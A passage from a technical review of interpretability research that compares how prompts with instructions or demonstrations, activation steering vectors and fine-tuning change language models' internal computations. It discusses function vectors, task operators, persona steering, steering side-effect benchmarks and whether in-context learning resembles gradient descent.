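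That reading depends on comparing absolute scores, and the top heads generally score higher on demonstrations. The instruction heads have 25% of the demonstration heads' effect on demonstrations (0.0037 / 0.0147), and the demonstration heads have 28% of the instruction heads' effect on instructions (0.0019 / 0.0067). In the other three models that the study focuses on, the shares are 16–23% for the instruction heads and 33–50% for the demonstration heads, so the asymmetry is reversed. The accuracy results still favour Davidson and colleagues' reading, but the scores alone don't show which method's heads are more general.

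The instruction heads also matter for demonstrations. On demonstrations, they score roughly a thousand times as high as the typical head in this model, which scores about 0.000003. The effect of instructions also seems to be spread across more heads. In the four main models, the top 20 heads average 2.2 to 4.8 times as high a score with demonstrations as with instructions, but the gap narrows across the top 100. A list of 20 heads therefore leaves out more of the mechanism for instructions than of the one for demonstrations.

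### Adding both vectors

If the two vectors carry different information, adding both should work better than adding either one. It did in three of the four main models, but not in the base 8B. Davidson and colleagues take this as support for the common practice of putting an instruction and examples in the same prompt.

However, adding two vectors is also a larger intervention than adding one. As a control, the researchers added the same vector twice, and in some models and tests this did about as well as adding one of each. Part of the gain must therefore come from the size of the intervention. The control isn't perfectly matched, since doubling a vector doubles its length, while adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length gives one only about 1.4 times as long. The advantage of mixing was clearer when the researchers chose the best layer for each model, and when they tested each vector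 in the other's setting, for example by adding an instruction vector to a prompt with shuffled demonstrations. Some of the benefit probably comes from the two vectors carrying different information, but the study doesn't establish how much.

### What post-training contributes

Demonstration vectors worked in both base and post-trained models, whereas instruction vectors worked much better after post-training. Versions of OLMo 2 7B released from each stage of training show when this improvement occurred. Instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

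The base model was already good at following these instructions, so the first two stages probably didn't teach it to understand them. With the five best instructions for each task, it scored 82%, compared with 83–84% for the later versions. The stages did change how well 20 heads could capture the instruction's effect. Training may have concentrated a signal that was previously more spread out, or moved it to where this method can detect it. In the Llama models, the heads found only with instructions were several layers deeper than the demonstration heads before post-training and at almost the same depth afterwards, although the number of shared heads stayed the same.

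Davidson and colleagues also took instruction vectors from post-trained models and added them to the corresponding base models. In three of the five base models, accuracy rose substantially, nearly to the level the vectors reached in the post-trained versions, but it barely changed in the two Llama 3.2 models. So the later layers of at least some base models can already use the signal that a post-trained model produces from an instruction. In those models, post-training must have changed how the model produces the signal more than how it uses it.

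### Changes in how the model represents the input

Function vectors come from the last token, so they can't show whether a prompt changes how the model processes the question. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, looked at both the last token and the question. They asked base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to classify sentences by sentiment, topic or intent, with five categories for each. Some prompts listed the categories in an instruction, while others gave up to 40 labelled examples.

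Their main measure, manifold capacity, describes how easily a linear boundary can separate the activations for one category from the rest. Imagine projecting the activations onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until separation usually fails. If the switch from success to failure happens at D* dimensions and there are P categories, then

capacity = P / D*

With five categories, capacity is 0.25 if separation takes about 20 dimensions and 0.5 if it takes about 10.

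Demonstrations made the categories easier to separate at the sentence's own tokens, in the early and middle layers. Instructions hardly changed those tokens and acted mainly on the last token. At the sentence tokens, wrongly labelled examples helped about as much as correctly labelled ones. Examples of one task even made the categories of another easier to separate. For example, seeing sentences labelled by topic helped the model represent their sentiment. Demonstrations therefore work partly by preparing the model for a kind of input, whatever the task, which an instruction without sample sentences can't do in the same way.

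This seems to conflict with Cheng and Kriegeskorte's finding that instructions reorganise the activations of the text that follows them. One reason may be that the models differed, since Kirsanov and colleagues used only base models. They also measured the activations without intervening on them, so their results don't show which differences in the activations affect the answer.

The experiments did show one large mismatch between activations and answers. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples the prompt contained, but the separability of the categories at the last token barely changed. Even in the worst runs, the categories were more separable than with an instruction, although the instruction gave better answers on average. The activations contained the information needed to classify the sentence, but the final step that turns activations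 into words didn't use it well. An evaluator who sees a demonstration prompt fail like this should try other examples or an instruction before concluding that the model can't tell the categories apart.

Kirsanov and colleagues also tested soft prompts, which are vectors placed before the input and trained while the model's weights stay fixed. Soft prompts outperformed demonstrations but acted mostly in later layers and produced no early change at the sentence tokens.

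### What a fixed vector leaves out

A function vector adds the same numbers whatever the question, but demonstrations may affect each question differently. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, worked out exactly how demonstrations change an attention head's output. Splitting the head's weighted average into demonstration tokens and all other tokens gives

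u = w·u′ + b

Here u is the head's output with the demonstrations, u′ is what the output would be without attention to them, w is the share of attention on the other tokens, and b is the part of the output that comes from the demonstrations. If a head puts 70% of its attention on the demonstrations, w is 0.3 and the output is 0.3u′ + b. A function vector can only add, so it has no counterpart to w, which scales down what the head would have taken from the question.

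Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over 32 prompts at every head and kept separate averages for different parts of the text. They call the result a task operator. Applying it to prompts without demonstrations gave these accuracies in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | No demonstrations | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 1.6% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 71.1% |
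| Reverse a sequence | 0% | 6.3% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Remove duplicates | 0% | 2.3% | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| School maths problems | 37.9% | 41.7% | 75.8% | 80.1% |

On the maths problems, the function vector recovered 9% of the gap between no demonstrations and eight, while the operator recovered 90%. Some of that gap may be due to format, because the scoring treated whatever followed "The answer is" as the answer, and every demonstration contained that phrase. Function vectors don't always do this badly on harder tasks. In Qwen3 8B, a function vector reached 57% on removing duplicates, compared with 66% for the operator and 77% for demonstrations.

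The parts of the text that mattered also varied by task. In Qwen3 4B, changing only the fixed words around the question, such as "Input" and "Output", gave the operator's full 67% on translation. On reversing a sequence, it gave just 8%, compared with 39% when the researchers also changed the tokens of the question and answer. Comparing top heads at the last token may therefore cover most of what demonstrations do for translation but only a small part of what they do for reversal.

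Xiong and colleagues extracted operators only from demonstrations. But the equation holds for any stretch of context, so researchers could also extract an operator from an instruction and compare w and b head by head. That would be a fuller test than comparing two lists of 20 heads.

For at least one kind of task, instructions and demonstrations probably can't share the whole mechanism. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how models label sentences from examples, and finds that the demonstrations become a key-value memory inside the prompt. Certain heads use the class of the new sentence to look up the matching label. A bare instruction gives the model no labelled examples to look up, so it must get its answer in some other way, though the paper doesn't study instructions.

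### Could the two methods still share a representation?

The direct evidence on instructions comes from simple tasks and small models. Davidson and colleagues scored single tokens and left out six classification tasks because the instructions often didn't specify the answer format. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon et al., 2024) found that function vectors worked well for capitals and antonyms but poorly for making a toxic sentence polite. When the task was to turn negative text positive, they pushed the model the wrong way. On the tasks where the vectors failed, even the top 20 heads had little causal effect, so comparing lists of heads would reveal little about such tasks. Finding a software flaw may well be more like these tasks than like naming a capital.

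Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method also can't rule out a common representation. It could lie outside the attention heads, or in heads whose individual effects are too small for the method to select them.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give an example of what such a search can miss. They demonstrated each relation, such as "opposite of", through open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. The models included Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are far larger than any in Davidson and colleagues' study. For the same relation, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers tried to steer the 70B model towards the opposite of "salty", the open-ended English vector made "sweet" more likely, but the multiple-choice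 vector mostly made an opening bracket more likely.

Changing the format was therefore enough to make function vectors look unrelated, even though every prompt used demonstrations. Patching between formats still identified some of the same influential heads, so the heads overlapped more than their outputs did. Format could also explain some of the difference between instructions and demonstrations.

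Opiełka and colleagues also found heads that did represent a relation in much the same way in every format. Almost all of these were different from the function-vector heads. In the 70B model, the top 50 of each kind had only one in common. Vectors from these heads made "sweet" more likely whichever format they came from, but had almost no effect unless the prompt already contained examples of opposites. This shared representation could therefore strengthen the model's selection of a task but not start it. Nobody has yet reported whether a plain instruction activates the same heads.

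## Comparing steering with prompting

Researchers usually build steering vectors from activations they record on prompts, and adding such a vector often makes the model behave as if it had been given one of those prompts. One explanation is that the vector inserts the signal the prompt would have produced. Another is that a large enough change to the activations can produce the same answer through a different internal mechanism. There is evidence for both, though it comes from different tasks and mostly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

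### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe prompting and steering with one equation. They showed models up to 128 answered questions whose answers fit a persona, such as a psychopath, and then asked a new question of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" They also steered the models with a vector, the average activations on answers that fit the persona minus the average on answers that don't. They measured how likely the model was to give the persona's answer to the new question.

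The equation treats the model as weighing two hypotheses, that the persona applies and that it doesn't. In Bayesian statistics, you multiply the prior odds of a hypothesis by the strength of the evidence to get its new odds. On a log scale, multiplication becomes addition:

log odds of the persona = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds with no examples or steering, m is the steering strength, and a is the shift per unit of strength. N is the number of examples, and γ and α determine how fast their evidence accumulates. α would be zero if every example counted equally, but earlier work on long prompts found that later examples count for less. The steering term doesn't depend on the question or the examples, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change to the prior. You would expect a constant shift if the persona corresponds to a direction in the activations and later layers read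 that direction linearly.

To see how much steering replaces how many demonstrations, take some invented values: b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the examples contribute √N. The persona reaches even odds when the log odds are zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)) = (6 − 2m)²

| Steering strength | Examples needed for even odds | Examples replaced by the last unit of steering |
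|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | – |
| 1 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |

So one unit of steering is not equivalent to a fixed number of examples. The effect of steering on the model's answers also depends on the starting point. One unit raises the persona's probability from 0.25% to 1.8% with no examples, but from 27% to 73% with 25 examples. An evaluator who tests a vector only on questions without examples might discard it as a failure, even though it would make a large difference with examples.

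The equation, with four numbers fitted for each model and persona, predicted the measured probabilities well at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. It was 0.96 on a task where the 8B model learned from examples to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

The equation works only within limits, however. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering stops working as predicted beyond a strength of about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others. At very high strengths, the persona's probability drifts to 50% however many examples the prompt contains. Steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini. The equation also describes averages over 100 sets of examples, so an evaluator can't use it to predict whether her particular prompt will work.

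Half of the persona's answers were "Yes" and half were "No", so a vector that just favoured one word couldn't have produced these results. But the good fit doesn't show that examples and steering use the same components. Because the residual stream is a sum, two separate groups of components could each add to the log odds and produce the same curves. One side experiment suggests the relationship is more complicated than a single shared direction. When Bigelow and colleagues built vectors from prompts that already contained examples, their direction changed abruptly after the first example. These vectors also steered less effectively than vectors of the same length built from bare questions, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

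### Writing a prompt as steering

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, start from the prompt instead. They take a response that a model wrote under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and run the model on that response with and without the instruction. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives the prompt's effect at each token:

Δ = activation with the instruction − activation without it

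Adding Δ to the activations of the run without the instruction gives, by definition, the activations of the run with it. Any prompt can therefore be written as steering, so the question is whether Δ is simple. Standard steering treats Δ as one vector of constant size. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the size of Δ varied greatly between tokens, with a strong effect on some and almost none on others.

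They then trained a kind of steering that keeps a single direction in each layer but varies its strength:

new activation = old activation + α × λ(old activation) × z

Here z is the direction, α is the overall strength, and λ is a learned function that can switch the steering off at a given token. The score for how closely this imitated the prompt is the length of the error divided by the length of Δ, so 0 means perfect imitation and 1 means no closer than leaving the model alone. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, steering at every layer gave a lower error from layer 10 onwards than using a differently worded instruction for the same trait.

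This shows that a simple form of steering can closely imitate some prompts when trained to do so, but not that standard steering vectors already work this way. Adding a constant vector at one layer raised the error above 1 there, meaning the activations were further from the prompted ones than without steering. The error then fell below 1 in later layers, which suggests that these layers partly corrected the unusual input.

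One direction per layer also wasn't enough for some instructions. For several formatting instructions, training barely reduced the error. Individual models followed 49–71% of such instructions when steered at every layer with directions trained to match the prompt's activations, and 62–86% when prompted.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves a narrower equivalence inside a single attention head. Adding a token to the prompt changes the head's weighted average. Under certain conditions, changing the vector of an existing token can produce exactly the same average, because that token can replace the added one's contribution. This requires a direction that changes how much attention the token receives without changing the content it supplies. The proof holds everything else in the layer fixed, and the right change depends on which token is attending to the context. It therefore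 shows that steering could reproduce one step of prompting, but not that it reproduces a whole run.

### What a shift can't do

Adding a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount. The maps that Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted between prompts show how much of a prompt's effect such a shift can capture. There are five kinds, and each includes the one before it:

| Map | Formula | What it adds |
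|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | Shifts all points equally |
| Rigid map with uniform scaling | c·xQ + b | Rotates, reflects and resizes the whole cloud of points |
| Rigid map with axis-wise scaling | xQD + b | Stretches each axis by a different amount after rotation |
| Affine map | xM + b | Stretches and mixes dimensions in any combination |
| Nonlinear map | g(x) + b | Bends the cloud |

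Translation explained the largest share of the change in activations, probably because a new question moves the activations for all stories in a common direction. But it can't change the distance between any two stories x and y:

(x + b) − (y + b) = x − y

Suppose each story has two coordinates, topic and emotion. Under a prompt about topic, a sad story about work is at (0, 0), a happy story about work is at (0, 1), and a sad story about holidays is at (4, 0), so the two work stories are closer. Under a prompt about emotion, the two sad stories should be closer instead, which requires shrinking the topic coordinate and stretching the emotion coordinate. Shifting, rotating or resizing all the points together can't do this, because the distance between the work stories and the distance between the sad stories stay in the ratio 1 to 4.

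Models usually spread information such as emotion over many dimensions, so a map has to mix dimensions as well as stretch them to recover the distances under the target prompt. Axis-wise scaling could be enough if emotion had its own axis. The need for mixing would explain why the affine map was the first to nearly recover the distances. The nonlinear map did only a little better.

Translation alone still changed the models' answers substantially, so it can change which attribute the model reports without grouping the stories by that attribute. In the terms of the first section, this looks like selection without all the reorganisation that normally accompanies it.

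The affine map does better partly because it is more flexible. In Llama 3 8B, it has about 17 million parameters, compared with 4,096 for translation. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested every map on new stories or images, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the result. The maps also largely carried over to paraphrases of the target prompt. They studied only instructions, so demonstrations might need a different kind of map.

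### Does the model compute from the edited state?

Shih and colleagues argue against a common mechanism and propose a stricter test than checking whether the answer changes. Suppose a model is keeping a running total and has just written "5". We edit its activations so that they represent 7, but leave the written "5" unchanged. If the next step is "add 3" and the model answers 10, it may have computed 7 + 3, or the edit may only have made "10" more likely. To find out which happened, we change the next step to "double it". A model that computes from the edited total will answer 14.

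Their actual task has eight states, each combining a position on a two-by-two grid with a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves so far. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write down the state after every move. Then, at the token for the hidden bit, they edited a 16-dimensional part of the residual stream, which they call a register, to represent the opposite value.

The model's next hidden bit agreed with the edited state 80% of the time under one set of rules for the moves and 91% under another. After edits in random directions, it agreed about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. They also copied in activations from a run with a different continuation. Under the first set of rules, the model applied the current move in 80% of these cases and reproduced the other run's continuation in 20%.

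Models that hadn't learned to write out each state scored at chance on the same test, although the researchers could read the hidden bit perfectly from the models' activations. So a model's activations can contain a value that the model doesn't use in the next step.

Shih and colleagues then built a function vector for the same task. It produced the target next state in 64.3% of new examples, not far below the register edit's 80%. Yet its cosine similarity with the register edit was only 0.254, and only 5.7–13.4% of its squared length lay within the register's 16 dimensions. The answers alone would not have shown that the two edits changed different things.

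I think these numbers leave more room for overlap than they first appear to. The function vector was also 2.19 times as long as the register edit, so its component in the edit's direction was roughly 2.19 × 0.254 = 0.56 times as long as the edit. The vector may therefore have contained the register edit at about half strength, along with much else. Removing that component and testing the rest would show which part changes the answer. Shih and colleagues also acknowledge that later layers could convert the vector into a register edit.

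### Natural activations and oversized vectors

Ordinary word tasks have no known register to edit, so Shih and colleagues used a weaker test for these tasks. If a steering vector recreates the state that a good prompt produces, copying that state directly into the model should work too. They tested Qwen on changing verbs to the past tense and Llama on translating English to Spanish, starting from prompts with shuffled demonstrations.

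As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with its value from a correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. This made both models prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. They then measured other interventions as a share of that effect:

| Change at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
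| Function vector at working size | 54% | 82% |

When the researchers copied the natural activation at a single layer, it had almost no effect. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change. So in these two settings, steering doesn't work by recreating the prompted state at the layer where the researchers add the vector.

However, the choice of layer makes this test hard to pass. The researchers built the vectors from attention heads in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but added them at layers 7 and 8. The heads that normally bring in the task signal haven't run by then, so the natural activation can't contain their output. The early layer also helps explain the extreme ratios. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that the change a prompt causes is tiny in early layers and grows by a factor of a hundred or more towards the top. A vector that is 77 times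 too long at layer 7 might be much closer to natural size at layer 18. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a steered run comes to resemble a prompted one in later layers.

Shih and colleagues also added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, subtracting it removed the task-specific effect unless they did so late in the network, around layers 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. They conclude that the model doesn't quickly turn the vector into a task state that sustains itself. But the result would be the same if the vector stayed in the residual stream until later layers read it, just as they might read the heads' natural output.

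Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with a shared mechanism. They assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels in the prompt, then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment 93% of the time and Llama 70%. The effect of steering didn't swap with the labels, and part of it stayed with the same label. If the vector had only selected the task, we would expect later layers to compute the answer and then output the label the prompt assigned to it.

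The two sides conflict less than they seem to. Bigelow and colleagues predict how often a model will give an answer but don't identify the components that produce it, so their equation could hold even if steering and examples work through different components. Shih and colleagues test the internal mechanism directly, but only in two settings, which they chose because steering worked well there, and only with edits to one token at one layer. Their oversized vectors may not be typical either. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, steering already had a clear effect at strengths of 3 or less, meaning that the vectors were at most three times as long as the average difference they came from.

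I think the results favour the view that steering and prompting share some internal machinery. Steering can make a model select a task that a prompt would also select, and the later layers probably then perform much of the same computation. This fits Todd and colleagues' finding that function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers. But a steered model can pass through states that no prompt would produce, so successful steering doesn't show that some prompt could have the same effect.

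### Reliability and side effects

If steering pushes a model into unusual states, we might expect it to be less reliable than prompting and to cause more damage. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to unrelated requests. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept (C), addressing the request (I) and fluency (F), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

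overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 on the three parts gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any part makes the overall score zero. Prompting averaged 0.894. The best steering-vector method, which learns its direction by training, averaged 0.543, and the standard method, which uses the difference between average activations, averaged 0.239. For every steering method, increasing the strength made the answers less relevant to the request.

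Later methods closed this gap. On AxBench, Heyman and Vandeputte's variable-strength steering, applied at every layer, scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger one, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075 at the same settings. Their method also induced personas better than prompting did in all three models they tested, at equal coherence. Imitating what prompts do to activations therefore made steering much more effective.

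But that comparison covered few side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerScope, a test suite that also measures knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. They compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. On the larger model, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their range.

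Steering also did more damage when the requests were in a different language from the training data. Yang and colleagues trained each method on English and tested it on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are results for the smaller model, with the English figure first in each pair:

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Share of overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 100% |
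| Variable-strength steering at every layer | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 92% |
| Difference between average activations | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 46% |

The concept carried over well to the new languages with all three methods, but the simplest vector made answers in those languages much less relevant. An evaluator who checks only for the target behaviour would miss this loss of relevance.

Some of the damage may come from steering too many tokens. Zhu and Zhu steered only a few, starting with the last token of the prompt, and then let the model continue unsteered. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the intended effect and preserved general abilities better than steering every token. Steering a single token sometimes worked too. The balance between control and damage was competitive with prompting.

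Both benchmarks mainly test whether a model can express a concept, which is easier than performing a difficult task. Their results on side effects are more relevant to capability evaluations. A vector might help a model select the right task but impair the mathematics or reasoning needed to complete it, and the evaluator would then underestimate what the model can do. To check for this, she can apply the same vector while the model works on unrelated problems it normally solves.

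## Comparing fine-tuning with prompting

Only fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but fine-tuning and prompting can both use the same worked examples. One influential theory holds that a model reading examples in its prompt is in effect fine-tuning itself. If that were true, an evaluator who had already prompted a model with examples would learn little by fine-tuning it on the same data. The mathematics behind the theory is sound, but it proves much less than this about real language models.

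### Is learning from demonstrations gradient descent?

Almost all fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly at each step in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples fastest. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) showed that a single simplified attention layer can make the same prediction as a model updated by one step of gradient descent.

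Suppose the task is to predict y from x with the model y = w·x, and w starts at 0. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error gives

w = η × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …)

where η is the step size. The prediction for a new input x is then

w·x = η × [y₁(x₁x) + y₂(x₂x) + …]

A "linear" attention layer, which skips the usual step of converting attention scores into shares that add up to one, can compute the same sum. It gives the first example a score of x₁x and multiplies that score by ηy₁, a value it reads from the example. It does the same for the other examples and adds the results. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and a new input of 3, gradient descent gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 6. The attention layer computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6. When the researchers trained attention-only transformers on such tasks, the weights came to match this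 construction.

In 2023, Dai and colleagues went further and claimed that demonstrations given to ordinary language models mimic fine-tuning of the model itself, not just of a tiny model like y = w·x. Their evidence was that both methods changed the outputs of the attention layers in similar directions. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) found two problems with this evidence. One was that the original measure rescaled the outputs before subtracting the starting output, so both changes still contained a trace of the starting output. Even two random changes could therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.25.

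The other problem was a missing baseline. On a corrected measure, a trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets, about the same as a model with random weights (0.04 to 0.18). A random model can't learn from demonstrations, so similarity at that level isn't evidence of a shared way of learning. On a second measure, based on changes in attention scores, the trained model scored clearly higher than the random one on two of the five datasets, so a weaker correspondence may still exist.

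The direction in which information flows also limits how closely fine-tuning can resemble prompting. In a prompted run, a layer's output can depend only on earlier layers, whereas fine-tuning changes each layer using an error signal that travels back from the output through all the later layers. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer from its own intermediate prediction. It resembled prompting more closely, but the average similarity rose only from 0.10 to 0.17.

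Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the theory had shown what some transformer could do, not what ordinary training on text produces. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built construction needs certain weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices are far less sparse. Gradient descent on a whole batch also gives the same result with the examples in any order, but a model's answers often change when you reorder the demonstrations. LLaMA-7B was also more sensitive to order than common variants of gradient descent.

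This argument rules out exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, but not a looser resemblance. Shen and colleagues' comparison of outputs is less decisive. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same one to eight examples that they put in the prompt, then compared the ten most probable next tokens. Prompting and fine-tuning agreed less than two prompts with the same examples in different orders did. But fine-tuned versions with different learning rates and training lengths also agreed poorly with each other, so part of the gap may come from the instability of fine-tuning on so few examples.

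### Demonstrations as a change in weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a different equivalence without simplifying the attention layer. Let a be the attention layer's output for the query alone, a′ its output when the prompt also contains demonstrations, and W the first weight matrix of the MLP that comes next. To get the effect of the demonstrations without including them, we need a change ΔW such that

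(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

The smallest change that works is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖ is its length. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), which is exactly the missing part. The change has rank one, which means that it responds to only one direction in its input and writes to only one direction in its output.

The theorem holds for any layer that can take context as input, including ordinary attention and recurrent networks, as long as a standard neural network follows it and a isn't zero. In a real transformer, where each layer adds to the residual stream, every block also needs an extra vector, a′ − a, which looks much like a steering vector. The proof covers a stack of such blocks. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the two computations differed by about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*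 (2025) extends the result, again with a rank-one change, but leaves models trained on language to future work.

So the effect of any prompt on a given query is equivalent to a change in weights. But the model never computes this change, and the equivalence also holds for meaningless prompts and untrained models, so it can't explain how a trained model uses demonstrations. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the token-by-token weight changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any sequence of weight changes can be written this way.

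Fine-tuning wouldn't find the same change, mainly because ΔW depends on the query. Suppose W leaves its input unchanged, and for "Egypt:" the demonstrations move the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 2). Then ΔW adds (0, 2) when the input is (1, 0). If the attention output for "Peru:" is (0, 1), the same ΔW adds nothing, because it maps every vector perpendicular to (1, 0) to zero. Fine-tuning has to find a single change that works for both countries.

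Even for one query, many weight changes produce the same output. The formula gives the smallest one, while gradient descent reduces the error on the training answers and may also change the attention weights. ΔW reproduces the answer the demonstrations lead the model to, even if it is wrong, whereas fine-tuning pushes the model towards the right answer.

The two changes can still be similar in simple cases. Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed change to as many as 100 queries, and it also approximated the effect of the demonstrations on new queries. In another test, the changes equivalent to prompting pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning. Both results come from small transformers doing linear regression, so researchers have had to examine the internals of language models to find out what happens in them.

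### What fine-tuning does to an existing circuit

In 2024, Prakash and colleagues studied a task in which the prompt lists what is in each of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F", and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B got 66% of these right, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions of the model fine-tuned only on arithmetic problems got 82%.

The circuit in the original model has 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group seems to read the structure of the earlier sentence about the box. The second detects the position of the right object in the list, the third passes that position to the last token, and the fourth uses it to copy the object's name.

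To see whether fine-tuning had replaced this circuit, the researchers ran the same 72 heads in each model and set every other head to its average output:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Same 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on instead of the whole model. With either LoRA or full fine-tuning, the original heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points gained, and some of that could come from the MLPs, which stayed on throughout. The rest of the gain needed more heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models directly, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original heads, and the added heads did the same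 jobs as the original ones.

The researchers then copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B, with the same prompt in both. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama's accuracy to the fine-tuned level, but these outputs contain the object's name, so the patch may have supplied the answer directly. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy well above Llama's usual level. This result is more informative because Llama still had to fetch the object with its own heads. Fine-tuning had therefore improved a signal that the original model could already use.

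Llama-7B could already do this task fairly well, but an evaluator is more likely to fine-tune a model that does badly. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses arithmetic tasks that the models mostly failed before training. For Pythia-1.4B, training all the weights raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.2% on sums with numbers up to 300, and from 15.7% to 91.5% on continuing number sequences. The researchers searched for the circuit before training and at ten checkpoints during it, and counted how many nodes (components) and edges (connections between components) entered or left the circuit.

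During fine-tuning, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, relative to the size of the first circuit. The edges changed mostly in the middle layers and hardly at all in the early layers, and the circuit stabilized as accuracy levelled off. The pattern was similar with LoRA and full fine-tuning, and in models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components into a new circuit, rather than just adding heads to the old one.

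Some of the contrast between nodes and edges comes from the method. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so nodes are bound to look more stable. The researchers also kept only the top 5% of edges, so small fluctuations could move a connection near the cut-off out of the circuit and back, and each move would count as a change. On most tasks, the first circuit reproduced more than 80% of the original model's behaviour, but that model's answers were mostly wrong, so this was not a working circuit for arithmetic.

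Another experiment suggests that the edge changes are more than noise. Wang and colleagues gave extra LoRA capacity to the five layers where the most edges had changed, and trained the model again. It scored 82.7% on the sums and 92.2% on the sequences, compared with 77.5% and 81.7% when five random layers got the same extra capacity.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that fine-tuning keeps most of the original components, and Prakash and colleagues' main comparison wouldn't have detected new connections between those components. Fine-tuning probably strengthens the existing computation when prompting already partly works, and reorganises it more when prompting mostly fails. In the second case, success after fine-tuning is weaker evidence of what a better prompt could have achieved. Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, and the reinforcement learning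 that produces reasoning models may have different effects.

### The same questions in prompted and fine-tuned models

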